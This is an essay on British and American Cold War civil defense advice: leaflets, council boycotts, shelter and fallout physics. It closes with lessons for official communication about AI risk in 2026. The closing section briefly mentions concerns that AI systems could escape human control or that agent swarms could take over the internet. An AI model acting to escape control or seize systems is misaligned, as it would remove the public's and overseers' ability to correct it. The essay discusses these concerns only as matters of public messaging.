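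Thatcher blamed the 20 Labour councils for stopping Hard Rock, and CND claimed a victory. Both accounts leave out how weak the plans were. Whitelaw had warned the Defence Secretary in June that the exercise was likely to go badly enough to discredit home defense and the government's handling of it. Officials admitted privately that some Conservative counties had also done no more than the minimum. Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s*, a history by a society that studies bunkers, suggests that the refusals probably came as a relief, because the councils would have had almost nothing to exercise with. The boycott stopped the exercise, but it also let ministers blame the councils for the state of the government's own preparations.

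### The doctors and the Home Office

In March 1983 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body, published a report on the medical effects of nuclear war. It concluded that the health service could not cope with the casualties from even a single one-megaton bomb. According to a Wellcome Collection article, the BMA estimated that burns would kill two to three million people in a large attack. The Home Office had left deaths from burns out of its calculations. It also expected fewer than a million deaths from fallout, while other estimates went as high as 11 million.

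Home Office officials wrote to the volunteer scientists who advised on civil defense in England and Wales, telling them that the BMA's report was "strongly influenced by CND-type propaganda". Kenneth Clarke, the health minister, was more careful, saying in Hansard (1983) that the report's conclusions rested largely on opinions about politics and defense, especially the likely scale of an attack.

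Clarke had a point, because nobody could know how many bombs would fall, and the total number of deaths depends heavily on that. But his objection does not justify leaving out burns, which an attack of any size would cause, and it does not affect the conclusion about one bomb. When the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal, an unofficial hearing, compared the rival calculations, a witness criticized the Home Office's assumptions about blast damage and about how well damaged buildings would keep out radiation. Even the Home Office's lower estimate, 17 million casualties, was far more than hospitals could treat.

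The dispute probably did the government more harm than the difference in the figures justified. Ministers could dismiss CND as partisan, but most people trusted doctors, and the BMA said it took no position on disarmament. By February 1986 a Home Office minister was telling MPs that the government did not make detailed estimates of casualties (Hansard, 1986).

### *When the Wind Blows* and *Threads*

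Raymond Briggs, an author of children's picture books, published *When the Wind Blows* in 1982. In the book, Jim and Hilda Bloggs, a retired couple living in the country, follow official leaflets to prepare for a nuclear attack. Jim unscrews the doors and leans them against the wall. The couple survive the explosion but slowly die of radiation sickness, still confident that the authorities will come. Briggs makes them likable and obedient so that readers direct their anger at the people who wrote the leaflets.

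*Threads*, which the BBC broadcast in September 1984, follows two Sheffield families through a nuclear attack and the years after it. The characters hear extracts from the *Protect and Survive* films on television as war approaches. One family builds a refuge from doors and mattresses, but it does not save them. The council officials who are supposed to run the city are trapped in a basement under the town hall and die there. The director, Mick Jackson, had also made the BBC program that tested the garden shelter.

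These works came too late to start the revolt, since more than 60 councils had declared themselves nuclear-free before Briggs's book appeared, and Hard Rock had collapsed two years before *Threads*. They probably did more to shape how people remember the advice. Kirby's *Curator's Choice* (2026), written for the Imperial War Museums, describes the campaign's "indelible cultural legacy", which also includes a hit single by Frankie Goes to Hollywood. Some people now recall the booklet coming through their letterbox, or the films frightening them on television, but the government never delivered the booklet to households, and broadcasters showed only extracts from the films.

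### From nuclear war to floods

After Hard Rock, the government changed the law. Regulations that Parliament approved in 1983 required councils to keep their war plans up to date, maintain emergency centers, train staff and take part in exercises. For the first time since the revival of civil defense in the 1970s, councils also had to plan for evacuation. Whitelaw had predicted that presenting the regulations as preparation for disasters of any kind would demoralize the government's supporters and "enormously encourage CND".

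Councils could meet the formal requirements without being ready. In 1986 the Home Office set deadlines and threatened to withhold grants from councils that missed them. Two years later, only half of the county emergency centers and 140 of the 400 centers that districts needed were working. In one regional exercise, planners who had counted on school kitchens to feed survivors learned that the gas and water would have stopped early.

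The Civil Protection in Peacetime Act of 1986 ended much of the quarrel by letting councils use civil defense resources for floods, accidents and other emergencies. Labour supported it, and councils that refused to rehearse for nuclear war could still plan for a chemical spill. Arnold attributes this change mostly to the thaw between East and West after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. But the Conservatives had already promised the measure in their 1983 manifesto, when relations with Moscow were very bad. The thaw may have made the bill easier to pass, but the idea came from the years of council resistance.

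The British government never published a successor to *Protect and Survive*. Preston (2015) argues in *The strange death of UK civil defence education in the 1980s* that this was due to both bad publicity and the competing aims of the institutions involved.

### Why Americans rejected crisis relocation

The American plan required much more of people. About 145 million of them, roughly two thirds of the population, would leave some 400 likely target areas for small "host" towns. FEMA, which by then ran American civil defense, hoped to move them in about three days. Evacuees would bring food, bedding and shovels, and would pile earth against public buildings to turn them into fallout shelters. Officials estimated that 80 percent of Americans could survive a large attack if the plan worked.

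Supporters pointed out that the Soviet Union also had evacuation plans. They argued that if it emptied its cities in a crisis and the United States could not, it would have the advantage. Critics replied that evacuating American cities might convince Soviet leaders that an attack was coming, and so bring on the war. They also doubted that a small town could feed several times its own population.

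Few people outside the program had paid much attention to relocation in the 1970s. That changed when Ronald Reagan began a large nuclear buildup in 1981 and asked Congress for more civil defense money. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official responsible for strategic nuclear forces, did the plan lasting damage in an interview with Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times*. Jones said people could dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and throw three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he added.

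Three feet of earth stops nearly all the radiation from fallout, as the Atomic Energy Commission had told the public in 1955. But a hole covered with that much earth would not save anyone close to an explosion, and people farther away would still need food when they climbed out. Jones's claim that "everybody" would survive made reasonable advice about fallout sound like a joke about nuclear war. A Senate subcommittee called him in to explain the remark, and Scheer titled a book *With Enough Shovels*.

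Local governments then began refusing to take part. Under the plan, the people of Cambridge would have gone to Greenfield, a small town in western Massachusetts. In 1981 the Cambridge city council declined to participate and published a booklet on whether there was any place to hide. Boulder, Colorado, and Marin County, California, also refused, and by the middle of the decade more than a hundred cities and counties had done the same. They ran less legal risk than the British councils, because the federal government could pay for relocation planning but had little power to compel it. Congress kept granting more than half of the civil defense money that Reagan requested. The plan failed mainly because it required the cooperation of both the towns to be evacuated and the towns that would take people in.

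Many of the same people supported the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. As many as a million people attended a rally for the freeze in New York in June 1982. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, describes the freeze as the political expression of a wave of nuclear fear in Reagan's first term, and thinks Reagan undercut it in 1983 by proposing a defense against missiles. Unlike crisis relocation, that proposal promised protection without asking anyone to leave home or dig a shelter. In 1985 FEMA abandoned crisis relocation and, like the Home Office, focused more on planning for all kinds of emergencies.

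### What drove the rejection?

The content of the advice cannot by itself explain the revolt. British governments had issued much the same instructions for decades without provoking opposition on this scale. The two governments also gave opposite instructions and both publics rejected them, so it is hard to argue that either government would have succeeded with the other's plan. The details mattered mostly because they were easy to mock and gave local governments something specific to refuse.

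Missile policy explains the timing better. Both sets of plans had existed since the mid-1970s, but they became controversial only when governments began to prepare for new nuclear weapons. Opposition to those weapons produced the campaigners, but it cannot account for everyone who scoffed at civil defense, because many of them still wanted the weapons. In Britain, support for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally had fallen to 15 percent by 1983, when Thatcher won reelection easily. Reagan won 49 states the following year.

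Distrust explains the breadth of the opposition better than missiles do, because it could unite people who disagreed about the bomb. Buscemi describes an alliance of scientists, artists, doctors, Labour politicians and local councils against the British campaign, and Huntingdon's Conservatives shared some of its complaints. All of them could see that the public had a booklet instead of the bunkers provided for ministers. They had also heard ministers describe civil defense sometimes as a humanitarian service and sometimes as part of the nuclear deterrent. This evidence is indirect because it comes from organized critics and officials rather than surveys of the public.

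The distrust was partly justified. The *Protect and Survive* campaign told people that nowhere in the United Kingdom was safer than anywhere else, so they might as well stay where they were. In October 1982 a government working group privately reported that this policy was "largely discredited in the public mind" and impossible to justify to people living in obvious target areas. It recommended evacuating about 14 million of them. The Ministry of Defence foresaw "considerable problems of public presentation", and the Ministry of Agriculture said it could not feed so many displaced people.

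## Would the advice have saved lives?

Whether the advice was false reassurance is largely a question of physics. Ducking and fallout shelters would have saved people at some distance from an explosion but done little for people close to it. How many people fell into each group would have depended mostly on the number and size of the bombs.

### Does ducking help?

Light from a nuclear explosion arrives at once, but the blast wave arrives later. According to FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, the current American manual for emergency planners, the wave covers about a mile every five seconds once it is a few miles out. Somebody five miles away would have about 20 seconds between the flash and the blast. The wave moves faster closer in, and a person a mile away would have only a few seconds.

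Many people would use the time between the flash and the blast to go to the window and see what the light was. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Response Planning* (2009), a study of nuclear terrorism, warns that this could increase injuries from glass. It notes that a significant number of the victims who reached field hospitals in Nagasaki had such injuries.

A more recent test of the advice came in February 2013, when a meteor exploded high above the region around Chelyabinsk, a Russian city, with the energy of roughly 500 kilotons of TNT. The blast wave took about two minutes to reach the city. Some 1,500 people sought medical help, most of them for cuts from broken glass, and nobody died. Yulia Karbysheva, a schoolteacher, saw the flash and told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. She stayed standing and the glass cut her badly, but none of the children was hurt. This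 is evidence that ducking protects people from broken glass, though it comes from only one classroom. The meteor also produced no nuclear radiation and far less heat at ground level than a bomb would.

The number of people threatened by flying glass depends on their distance from the explosion. FEMA expects very few survivors within half a mile of a 10-kiloton bomb exploding on the ground. Between half a mile and a mile, the blast would destroy most wooden houses, and a school desk is poor protection in a collapsing building. Between one and three miles, most windows would break, many violently enough to injure people, but buildings would generally remain standing. This outer ring makes up almost nine tenths of the area within three miles, but it would contain a smaller share of the casualties because an attacker would probably aim at the crowded center.

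Ducking is less reliable against burns. The flash alone caused 83 to 91 percent of burn cases among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Photographs show burns that follow the outline of the victims' clothes, so even cloth gave some protection. But the heat from a small bomb arrives within the first few seconds, and anyone who waits for the flash before ducking has already absorbed some of it. Livermore concludes that "duck and cover" can protect against both glass and heat, but only for people who react properly within those few seconds. The FCDA therefore had good reason to want the drop to be a reflex.

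A hydrogen bomb gives people at the edge of the damage more time to get down than a smaller bomb does. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's 1955 report, which Strauss introduced, very large weapons also deliver their heat over a longer period. By the usual scaling rule, a 10-megaton bomb would put the ring of broken windows 10 to 30 miles away, where people would have most of a minute or more to get down. The drill was useless for people in the center, which was now 20 miles across. Burns also reach farther relative to blast as bombs get bigger, so many people whose houses survived would still face burns and fires.

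### How fast does fallout fade?

Fallout loses strength quickly at first and then more slowly. Planners use a rule of thumb that each time its age multiplies by seven, the dose rate falls to a tenth. The formula behind the rule is:

dose rate after t hours = dose rate at one hour × t^−1.2

Suppose all the dust has landed by one hour after the explosion and gives off 1,000 roentgens an hour then. A shelter with a protection factor of 40, the minimum that American officials came to accept for public shelters in the 1960s, reduces the dose to one-fortieth of what it would be outside. Adding up the hourly doses from the formula gives the total doses.

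| Time since explosion | Rate outdoors (per hour) | Rate in shelter (per hour) | Total outdoors since hour one | Total in shelter since hour one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 100 | 2.5 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 49 hours | 10 | 0.25 | 2,700 | 68 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 0.025 | 3,400 | 86 |

Livermore estimates that, without medical treatment, a short-term dose of 100 roentgens would kill fewer than 5 percent of healthy adults, 300 would kill 30 to 50 percent, and 600 would kill nearly all of them. (Livermore uses different units, but for fallout they are nearly equal to roentgens.) In this example, a person outdoors would receive a fatal dose within an hour, while almost everyone in the shelter would live.

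Ordinary buildings vary widely in how much protection they give. Livermore gives a wooden house a protection factor of 2 or 3 and a basement 10 to 20. Over the same two weeks, people upstairs in the wooden house would receive at least 1,100 roentgens and die. People in the basement would receive 170 to 340, and some of them would die too. Improving a basement could therefore greatly increase their chances of survival.

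### One atomic bomb in 1951

According to Wellerstein, Soviet bombs in 1951 had no more than twice the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. If one had exploded high above an American city, as the bombs did over Japan, it would have produced little local fallout. The danger would have come from blast, heat, fire and initial radiation. Getting down quickly was good advice for most people more than a mile or two from the explosion.

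Of the three cases, the official advice best suits a ground burst of the same bomb. The worked example would then apply to some places downwind. Livermore expects the most dangerous fallout from a 10-kiloton ground burst to land within about 20 miles. The official booklet's advice to stay indoors for a while would have helped there, although it did not prepare anyone for a day or more in a basement. Fire engines, doctors and food could have come from undamaged towns.

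### A hydrogen bomb attack around 1960

By 1960 the advice offered almost nothing to people near the targets. The Commission's report had openly stated that ordinary city buildings would not give enough protection there, and missiles had since made its alternative, evacuation, impractical.

The case for shelters was physically sound for people downwind of an explosion. Livermore's protection factors for a concrete blockhouse with 12-inch walls range from 30 to 1,000. At a factor of 100, a family in the worked example would receive 34 roentgens in two weeks, too little to make most people ill. In an ordinary basement, they would receive up to 340.

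But a large attack would also have made the fallout worse, because dust from several bombs could land on the same town. If the radiation were three times as intense, or 3,000 roentgens an hour one hour after detonation, the two-week dose at a protection factor of 40 would be about 260 roentgens, enough to kill some people. The dose in an ordinary basement with a factor of 10 would be fatal. Nobody could know in advance which of these cases a given county would face.

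Two weeks might not be long enough either. Even in the original example, someone who came out after two weeks and lived outdoors for the next six would receive about another 380 roentgens. The body copes better with a dose spread over weeks, and few people would be outdoors all day, but farmers could hardly have gone back to work as usual. The older FEMA guide *Are You Ready?* advised that people in the worst-affected areas might have to shelter for up to a month.

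### Britain in 1980

*Protect and Survive* contained more sound physics than its critics admitted. The Home Office told people that heat and blast could kill up to five miles from an explosion. FEMA's figures imply that a one-megaton bomb would seriously damage buildings out to about that distance. The much-mocked advice to paint the windows also made sense, since the heat arrives before the blast breaks the glass.

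The booklet gave no protection factor for the refuge of doors and earth, but it can be estimated roughly. The Atomic Energy Commission's figure for a cellar under three feet of earth implies that every three inches halves the radiation, so a foot would cut it to about a sixteenth. Livermore assigns a factor of 10 to multistory brick buildings, and a solid British house might come close. Multiplying 16 by 10 gives a protection factor of 160. Gaps, open ends and thin spots would let in much more radiation than this assumes, but a carefully built refuge could plausibly have reached 40.

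Building the refuge carefully would have been hard. A foot of earth on a door weighs more than half a ton, and a family would have had to dig and carry that much for each door, perhaps in a few days. People in flats might have had no earth to dig. A refuge covered with clothes and a few books would have added little to the protection the house already gave, and an explosion that took off the roof or brought down a wall would have reduced that protection. Broken windows would have mattered less, because the main danger is radiation from dust on the ground and the roof, not dust in the air.

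The number of bombs was a bigger problem. Square Leg, an official exercise in September 1980, assumed about 130 warheads. If each created a circle of severe danger five miles in radius, and none of the circles overlapped, they would cover about 10,000 square miles. That is about a ninth of the United Kingdom, but it would include many of the largest towns. In the rest of the country, the refuge could have saved many people from fallout, at least for the first two weeks.

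### What the shelter arithmetic leaves out

A protection factor does not account for fire, which can force people out just when the fallout is at its worst. FEMA advises people to deal with the immediate threat first, which means leaving a burning building even if the radiation outside is dangerous. It considers firestorms unlikely in modern American cities but admits that nuclear fires there are not well understood. Broken gas pipes could start fires long after the flash, when firefighters might have no water and find the roads blocked.

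Many of the injured would die for lack of ordinary treatment. The United States has about 1,800 beds in specialized burn centers, and FEMA expects even a small nuclear explosion to overwhelm them. Livermore estimates that treatment would also cut deaths from radiation sickness at a dose of 300, from 30–50 percent to 15–30 percent. After an attack on many cities, most people would have to go without treatment.

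A family that emerged safely from its shelter after two weeks would have eaten its stored food and would depend on whatever farms and trucks were still working.

Officials in the 1950s did not know that burning cities might also change the climate. In the 1980s scientists warned of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Rain and other processes clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere can stay there for years. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how the resulting colder, drier weather could cut crop yields and livestock production. Food shortages would then spread to countries that had not been bombed.

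The size of the effect is very uncertain because researchers have to estimate how much of a modern city would burn, what kind of smoke it would give off and how high the smoke would rise, and each step adds uncertainty. The committee did no modeling of its own and was not asked to consider fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. An article on Common Dreams cites recent research suggesting that nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. The range is wide because the death toll depends heavily on the soot.

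The committee criticizes many older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries have today, but the superpowers did have tens of thousands of warheads in 1980. Even if they had used only half, the share the committee thinks is more realistic, the older assumptions are less exaggerated for 1980 than for now. The Home Office wrote *Protect and Survive* before the main studies of nuclear winter appeared, so blaming it for leaving out the subject would be unfair. The possibility of nuclear winter still weakens any claim, made with hindsight, that a well-built refuge would have brought a family through a full-scale war.

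### What the US government advises now

American advice still includes ducking and sheltering. The *Nuclear Blast* page from Prince William County, Virginia, tells anyone caught outside to lie flat and cover their head, because the blast could take 30 seconds or more to arrive. FEMA's advice for what to do next is "Get inside, stay inside, stay tuned." People are told to go to a basement or the middle of a large, solid building and plan to stay for 12 to 24 hours. FEMA considers a shelter adequate if its protection factor is at least 10, which rules out cars and wooden houses without basements.

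Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory based its recommendations on simulations of a 10-kiloton bomb in Washington and another in Los Angeles. Cold War planners often drew fallout as a cigar shape pointing downwind. Livermore used real weather records, with winds blowing in different directions at different heights, and got irregular patterns that would be hard to recognize from the ground. That counts against advising people to escape by moving sideways out of the fallout, since they may not know which way to go.

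For Washington, the researchers worked out what would happen to people at the Capitol:

- Anyone outdoors would receive a potentially fatal dose in less than 15 minutes.
- People in a poor shelter, with a protection factor of 3, would receive one within a few hours.
- People in the core of the building, with a factor of 100, would receive only 16 units in four days.
- Those who sheltered there for an hour and then walked out of the area would receive about 70, nearly all of it on the way.
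- Those who waited a full day before walking out would receive about 17.

The exact doses depend on one day's weather and an assumed walking speed, and Livermore does not call them definitive. The advantage of waiting holds much more widely because it follows from the rapid decay of fallout.

People in poor shelters face a harder choice about whether to stay or move to a better one. Michael Dillon, a Livermore researcher, studied this choice in *Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation*. According to Science News' *In a nuclear attack, there’s no avoiding the brutal math*, Dillon found that someone in a wooden house should leave at once if a good shelter is within five minutes. If it is 15 minutes away, FEMA advises moving no later than half an hour after the explosion. Dillon estimated that getting people into adequate shelter quickly could save 10,000 to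 100,000 lives after a single small bomb in a large city. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warns in its training slides that many American homes do not provide adequate protection, so many people would have to move.

Lawrence Wein and two colleagues at Stanford also favored sheltering over evacuation. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Study Calls for Sheltering-in-Place in the Event of Nuclear Attack* reports their finding that sheltering would save many more lives in New York than in Washington, partly because New York is much more crowded. The details of how officials organized an evacuation had very little effect on the number of casualties.

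This research supports much of the old advice, but for a different kind of attack. FEMA's scenarios involve one bomb of up to 100 kilotons, and its planners expect help from the rest of the country to begin arriving within a few days. The Home Office asked people to shelter for two weeks, but a day in a basement can be enough after a single explosion because people then have somewhere safe to go.

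### Where officials stretched the advice

The shielding instructions were sound in all three cases for people who were outside the blast area but at risk from fallout. Ducking was also sound advice, and it remained so after the hydrogen bomb was developed for people far enough from the explosion. Critics who called these measures useless were wrong about many possible victims.

Officials erred mainly in letting people draw false conclusions from the advice. A child close to the explosion could duck and cover just as Bert the Turtle taught and still die, and the shelter films showed only a single bomb, which made a family's chances look better than they were. The FCDA was also sometimes misinformed. Wellerstein found that the Atomic Energy Commission shared so little with the agency that it was still treating a 20-kiloton bomb as standard well into the era of megaton weapons.

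The worst advice in *Protect and Survive* was to stay at home regardless of where people lived. Moving away was almost the only way a household could protect itself from a nearby explosion. Fallout might have been as dangerous in the country as in the towns, but a household could use earth and bricks to gain some protection from it.

The Home Office also told readers of the booklet that after the all-clear "you may resume normal activities". The calculations do not support that. Earlier in the booklet, it had advised that the first trips outside might have to last only a few minutes, and that people over 30 should make them where possible.

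## What does this history imply for official messages about AI risk?

Governments and technology companies now have to tell the public about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) that, like nuclear war in 1950, nobody has lived through. Some warnings are about hacking, which AI already makes easier, but the gravest are about AI systems that people could no longer control. Published comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually concern arms races and treaties, so most of the parallels with civil defense drawn here are inferences from the historical record.

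### Four lessons and the evidence for them

Contradictions that people could already see did more damage to civil defense than officials' private doubts. In 1980 the British public could compare a booklet about sheltering behind doors and bags of earth with the bunkers that ministers had built for themselves. The private doubts came out too late to turn anyone against civil defense at the time. The Strath Report stayed secret until 2002, and Oakes published his case from Eisenhower's private papers in the 1990s. Officials who privately doubt their own advice still risk losing the public's trust when the doubts come out, but this history supports that less strongly than one might expect.

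The best-supported lesson is that a warning should offer an action that works. Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis supports this, as do the surveys of the early 1960s, in which many Americans feared an attack but saw little they could do about it. Researchers who study fear appeals have drawn the same lesson, though mostly for health campaigns.

Delay also lets others inform the public first. The world learned about fallout when the crew of a fishing boat fell sick, and newspapers described *Protect and Survive* before the Home Office put it on sale. But many critics of civil defense had a deeper objection to nuclear weapons themselves, and earlier disclosure might only have helped them make their case. Operation Candor could have tested earlier disclosure, but Eisenhower never carried it out as planned.

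Finally, telling individuals to protect themselves can obscure who is responsible for protecting them. McEnaney makes a similar point about the American household campaign. Most people in 1960 still favored a law requiring public shelters, however, so the public was not entirely misled. The clearer result was that hardly any families built their own shelters.

### How far does the comparison hold?

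Private companies build the most advanced AI systems and also issue many of the warnings about them. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role in the 1950s, when it made the bombs and told the public about fallout, but it did not have to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

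It is hard to tell which way this conflict of interest biases what a company says. It might play down a danger to protect its sales, or play it up because a dangerous model sounds powerful or because it wants rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. But people tend to believe a speaker who seems to be arguing against his own interest, as a company may be doing when it asks the government to slow it down.

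The harms from AI are also less certain. By 1955 the Commission had measured fallout from a real explosion and could publish the dose at 160 miles. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. An official who turned such a worry into a firm prediction would make the same kind of mistake as the people who promised that Americans would survive.

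The efficacy lesson is hardest to apply to the most serious risks, because a family can do almost nothing at home about an AI system that nobody controls. By Rogers's formula, a household booklet would probably fail, however frightening it was. People can still vote and press for or against regulation. Oppenheimer wanted candor about the hydrogen bomb partly so that people could take part in decisions of this kind.

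Disclosure can also be more dangerous with AI. The Commission's fallout figures gave a Soviet general little help in planning an attack, but a criminal who reads exactly how an AI model broke into a computer system may be able to do the same.

### What the public already thinks

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and published the results that September. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25 percent rated its benefits as high.

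In an earlier Pew survey, of 5,410 adults in August 2024, about six in ten had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and about as many lacked confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. MacLean and his colleagues found more trust in officials in the early 1960s, but they asked different questions of a very different sample, so the comparison is rough. Even so, an official who warns about AI today probably cannot count on the trust that Kennedy had.

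In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. In all three experiments, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

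This is useful evidence against one argument for keeping quiet. But it measures how people felt soon after reading a headline, not what they did, and much of the research on fear appeals had the same problem. All three studies came before the AI hacking incidents of 2026, so public opinion may have changed since.

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, argues that people respond to "hazard" and "outrage" together. Hazard is how much harm something is likely to do, and outrage is everything else that makes a risk feel unacceptable, such as having no control over it or distrusting the people who imposed it. AI could score highly on outrage even if the hazard turned out to be small.

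Sandman and his colleague Jody Lanard advise officials not to over-reassure people or aim for zero fear, but to admit what they don't know and give people things to do. They consider real panic rare. Their advice rests more on past crises than on controlled experiments, though much of it matches what Eisenhower's panel said in 1956. Sandman does think officials should calm people who are very upset about a small risk, which usually means acknowledging their complaints first.

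### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and much else by scrambling data so that only the right people can read it. Organizations have been moving to newer methods, called post-quantum cryptography, that should also withstand attack by future quantum computers. In the first week of December 2026, people heard a confusing series of announcements about both the old methods and the new:

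- On Monday, November 30, Anthropic described a theoretical attack, found by unreleased AI models, on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.
- On Wednesday the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods.
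- The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was real and had nothing to do with Monday's.
- On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses.

Anyone who heard only Monday's and Wednesday's news could have concluded that the government was telling people to switch to encryption that had just been found faulty. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite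 rare". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Selling an asset that depends on cryptography can be a sensible response to news that some cryptography is weak, so this was not panic in the strict sense.

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said the newer US standards did not have these weaknesses and that the public faced no immediate threat. They had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Both companies would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, after previously planning to take several more years.

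The case for withholding the methods is very strong. In 1954 Val Peterson needed the fallout figures because local officials could not plan without them, whereas the owner of a computer network can follow the advice to switch without knowing how the attack works. Naming the affected algorithms would help a company with thousands of systems decide where to begin, but it would also show attackers where to look.

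Anthropic's record also makes its silence easier to accept. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail how an AI model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. The company had therefore published details when the danger was theoretical and withheld them when it was not, a rule that outsiders can understand and, to some extent, check.

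The reassurance was less careful. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that bank accounts were not being drained and that people did not need to hoard food. Both statements may have been true, but Sandman would probably object to the tone, and a frightened reader might wonder why anyone had mentioned hoarding. The companies also did not address messages that an adversary has already recorded. If the weaknesses allow someone to decrypt those messages, no upgrade will protect them.

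### Britain's response

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the public more specific reassurance. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). About 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. People who used reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything.

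That is close to the opposite of *Protect and Survive*, which left households to protect themselves. The protection comes from companies that can provide it, much as Swiss builders had to put shelters in new housing. Households need only leave automatic updates switched on, which nearly everybody can do.

Whitehouse refused to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The Prime Minister's office agreed with the American assessment that the risk was serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Confirmation by a second government helped because the public did not have to take the companies' word for the discovery. The confirmation was not fully independent, however, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from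 its American partner.

The two countries also conveyed different levels of urgency. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems, three and a half years after Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish. The gap may be justified, since a hospital cannot replace its software as fast as an AI company can, but officials did not explain it, and people notice such differences. If somebody exploits the weaknesses in 2028, the British timetable will look very bad.

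The delay in explaining the threat was shorter than those of the 1950s. The companies confirmed their part three days after the NSA's warning, whereas the Commission took almost a year after the Bravo test to publish its fallout report. The companies are still keeping some things secret, including how long they had known before that. So far, the episode suggests that officials can withhold technical details without losing control of the public discussion, provided they quickly say what the problem is not and who needs to act.

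### Who has to do the protecting?

The companies' August letter called for collective action and urged organizations to secure critical infrastructure while they still could, listing hospitals and water treatment plants among the places at risk. In Britain, the NCSC similarly warned in *Cyber chief* that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed and called for urgent investment.

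The actions these warnings recommend are effective, because repairing known flaws makes a network harder to attack. But the warnings also resemble the self-help policy of the 1950s. A small water company did not create the new danger and may not be able to pay for the repairs, just as a tenant in Queens could not build a blast shelter. The resemblance is imperfect because the companies that signed the letter have also restricted some of their products. In September, for example, OpenAI said it would limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Still, a warning that lists what hospitals should do would be fairer if it also listed what the model makers will do and who will pay.

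### From "hoax" to guardrails

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

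Those claims are hard to reconcile. If there was nothing to fear from AI, the government had no obvious reason to stop Anthropic from doing anything. British ministers had the same problem when they publicly described civil defense as a humanitarian service one month and as part of the nuclear deterrent the next.

By November 9 the President's tone was milder. He told CBS that the risks were manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear how open he was to them.

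Trump seems to have held a fairly steady position rather than undergone a conversion. He favored a few controls and opposed anything that would slow the industry, though he described the danger very differently in the two months. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on September 13, the day before the "hoax" posts, that he was not against some guardrails. In September, as in November, he also argued that regulation could help China overtake the United States.

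A president can have respectable reasons to play down AI risk. Alarm can do harm, and stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 because investors thought companies might build fewer data centers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks people have exaggerated the risks, though he has an obvious interest in selling chips. If he and the president are right, reassurance is accurate. But the word "hoax" implies that the people giving the warning are lying, and it leaves a president little room to change his mind if the evidence changes. He could have said that he found the warnings unconvincing and explained why.

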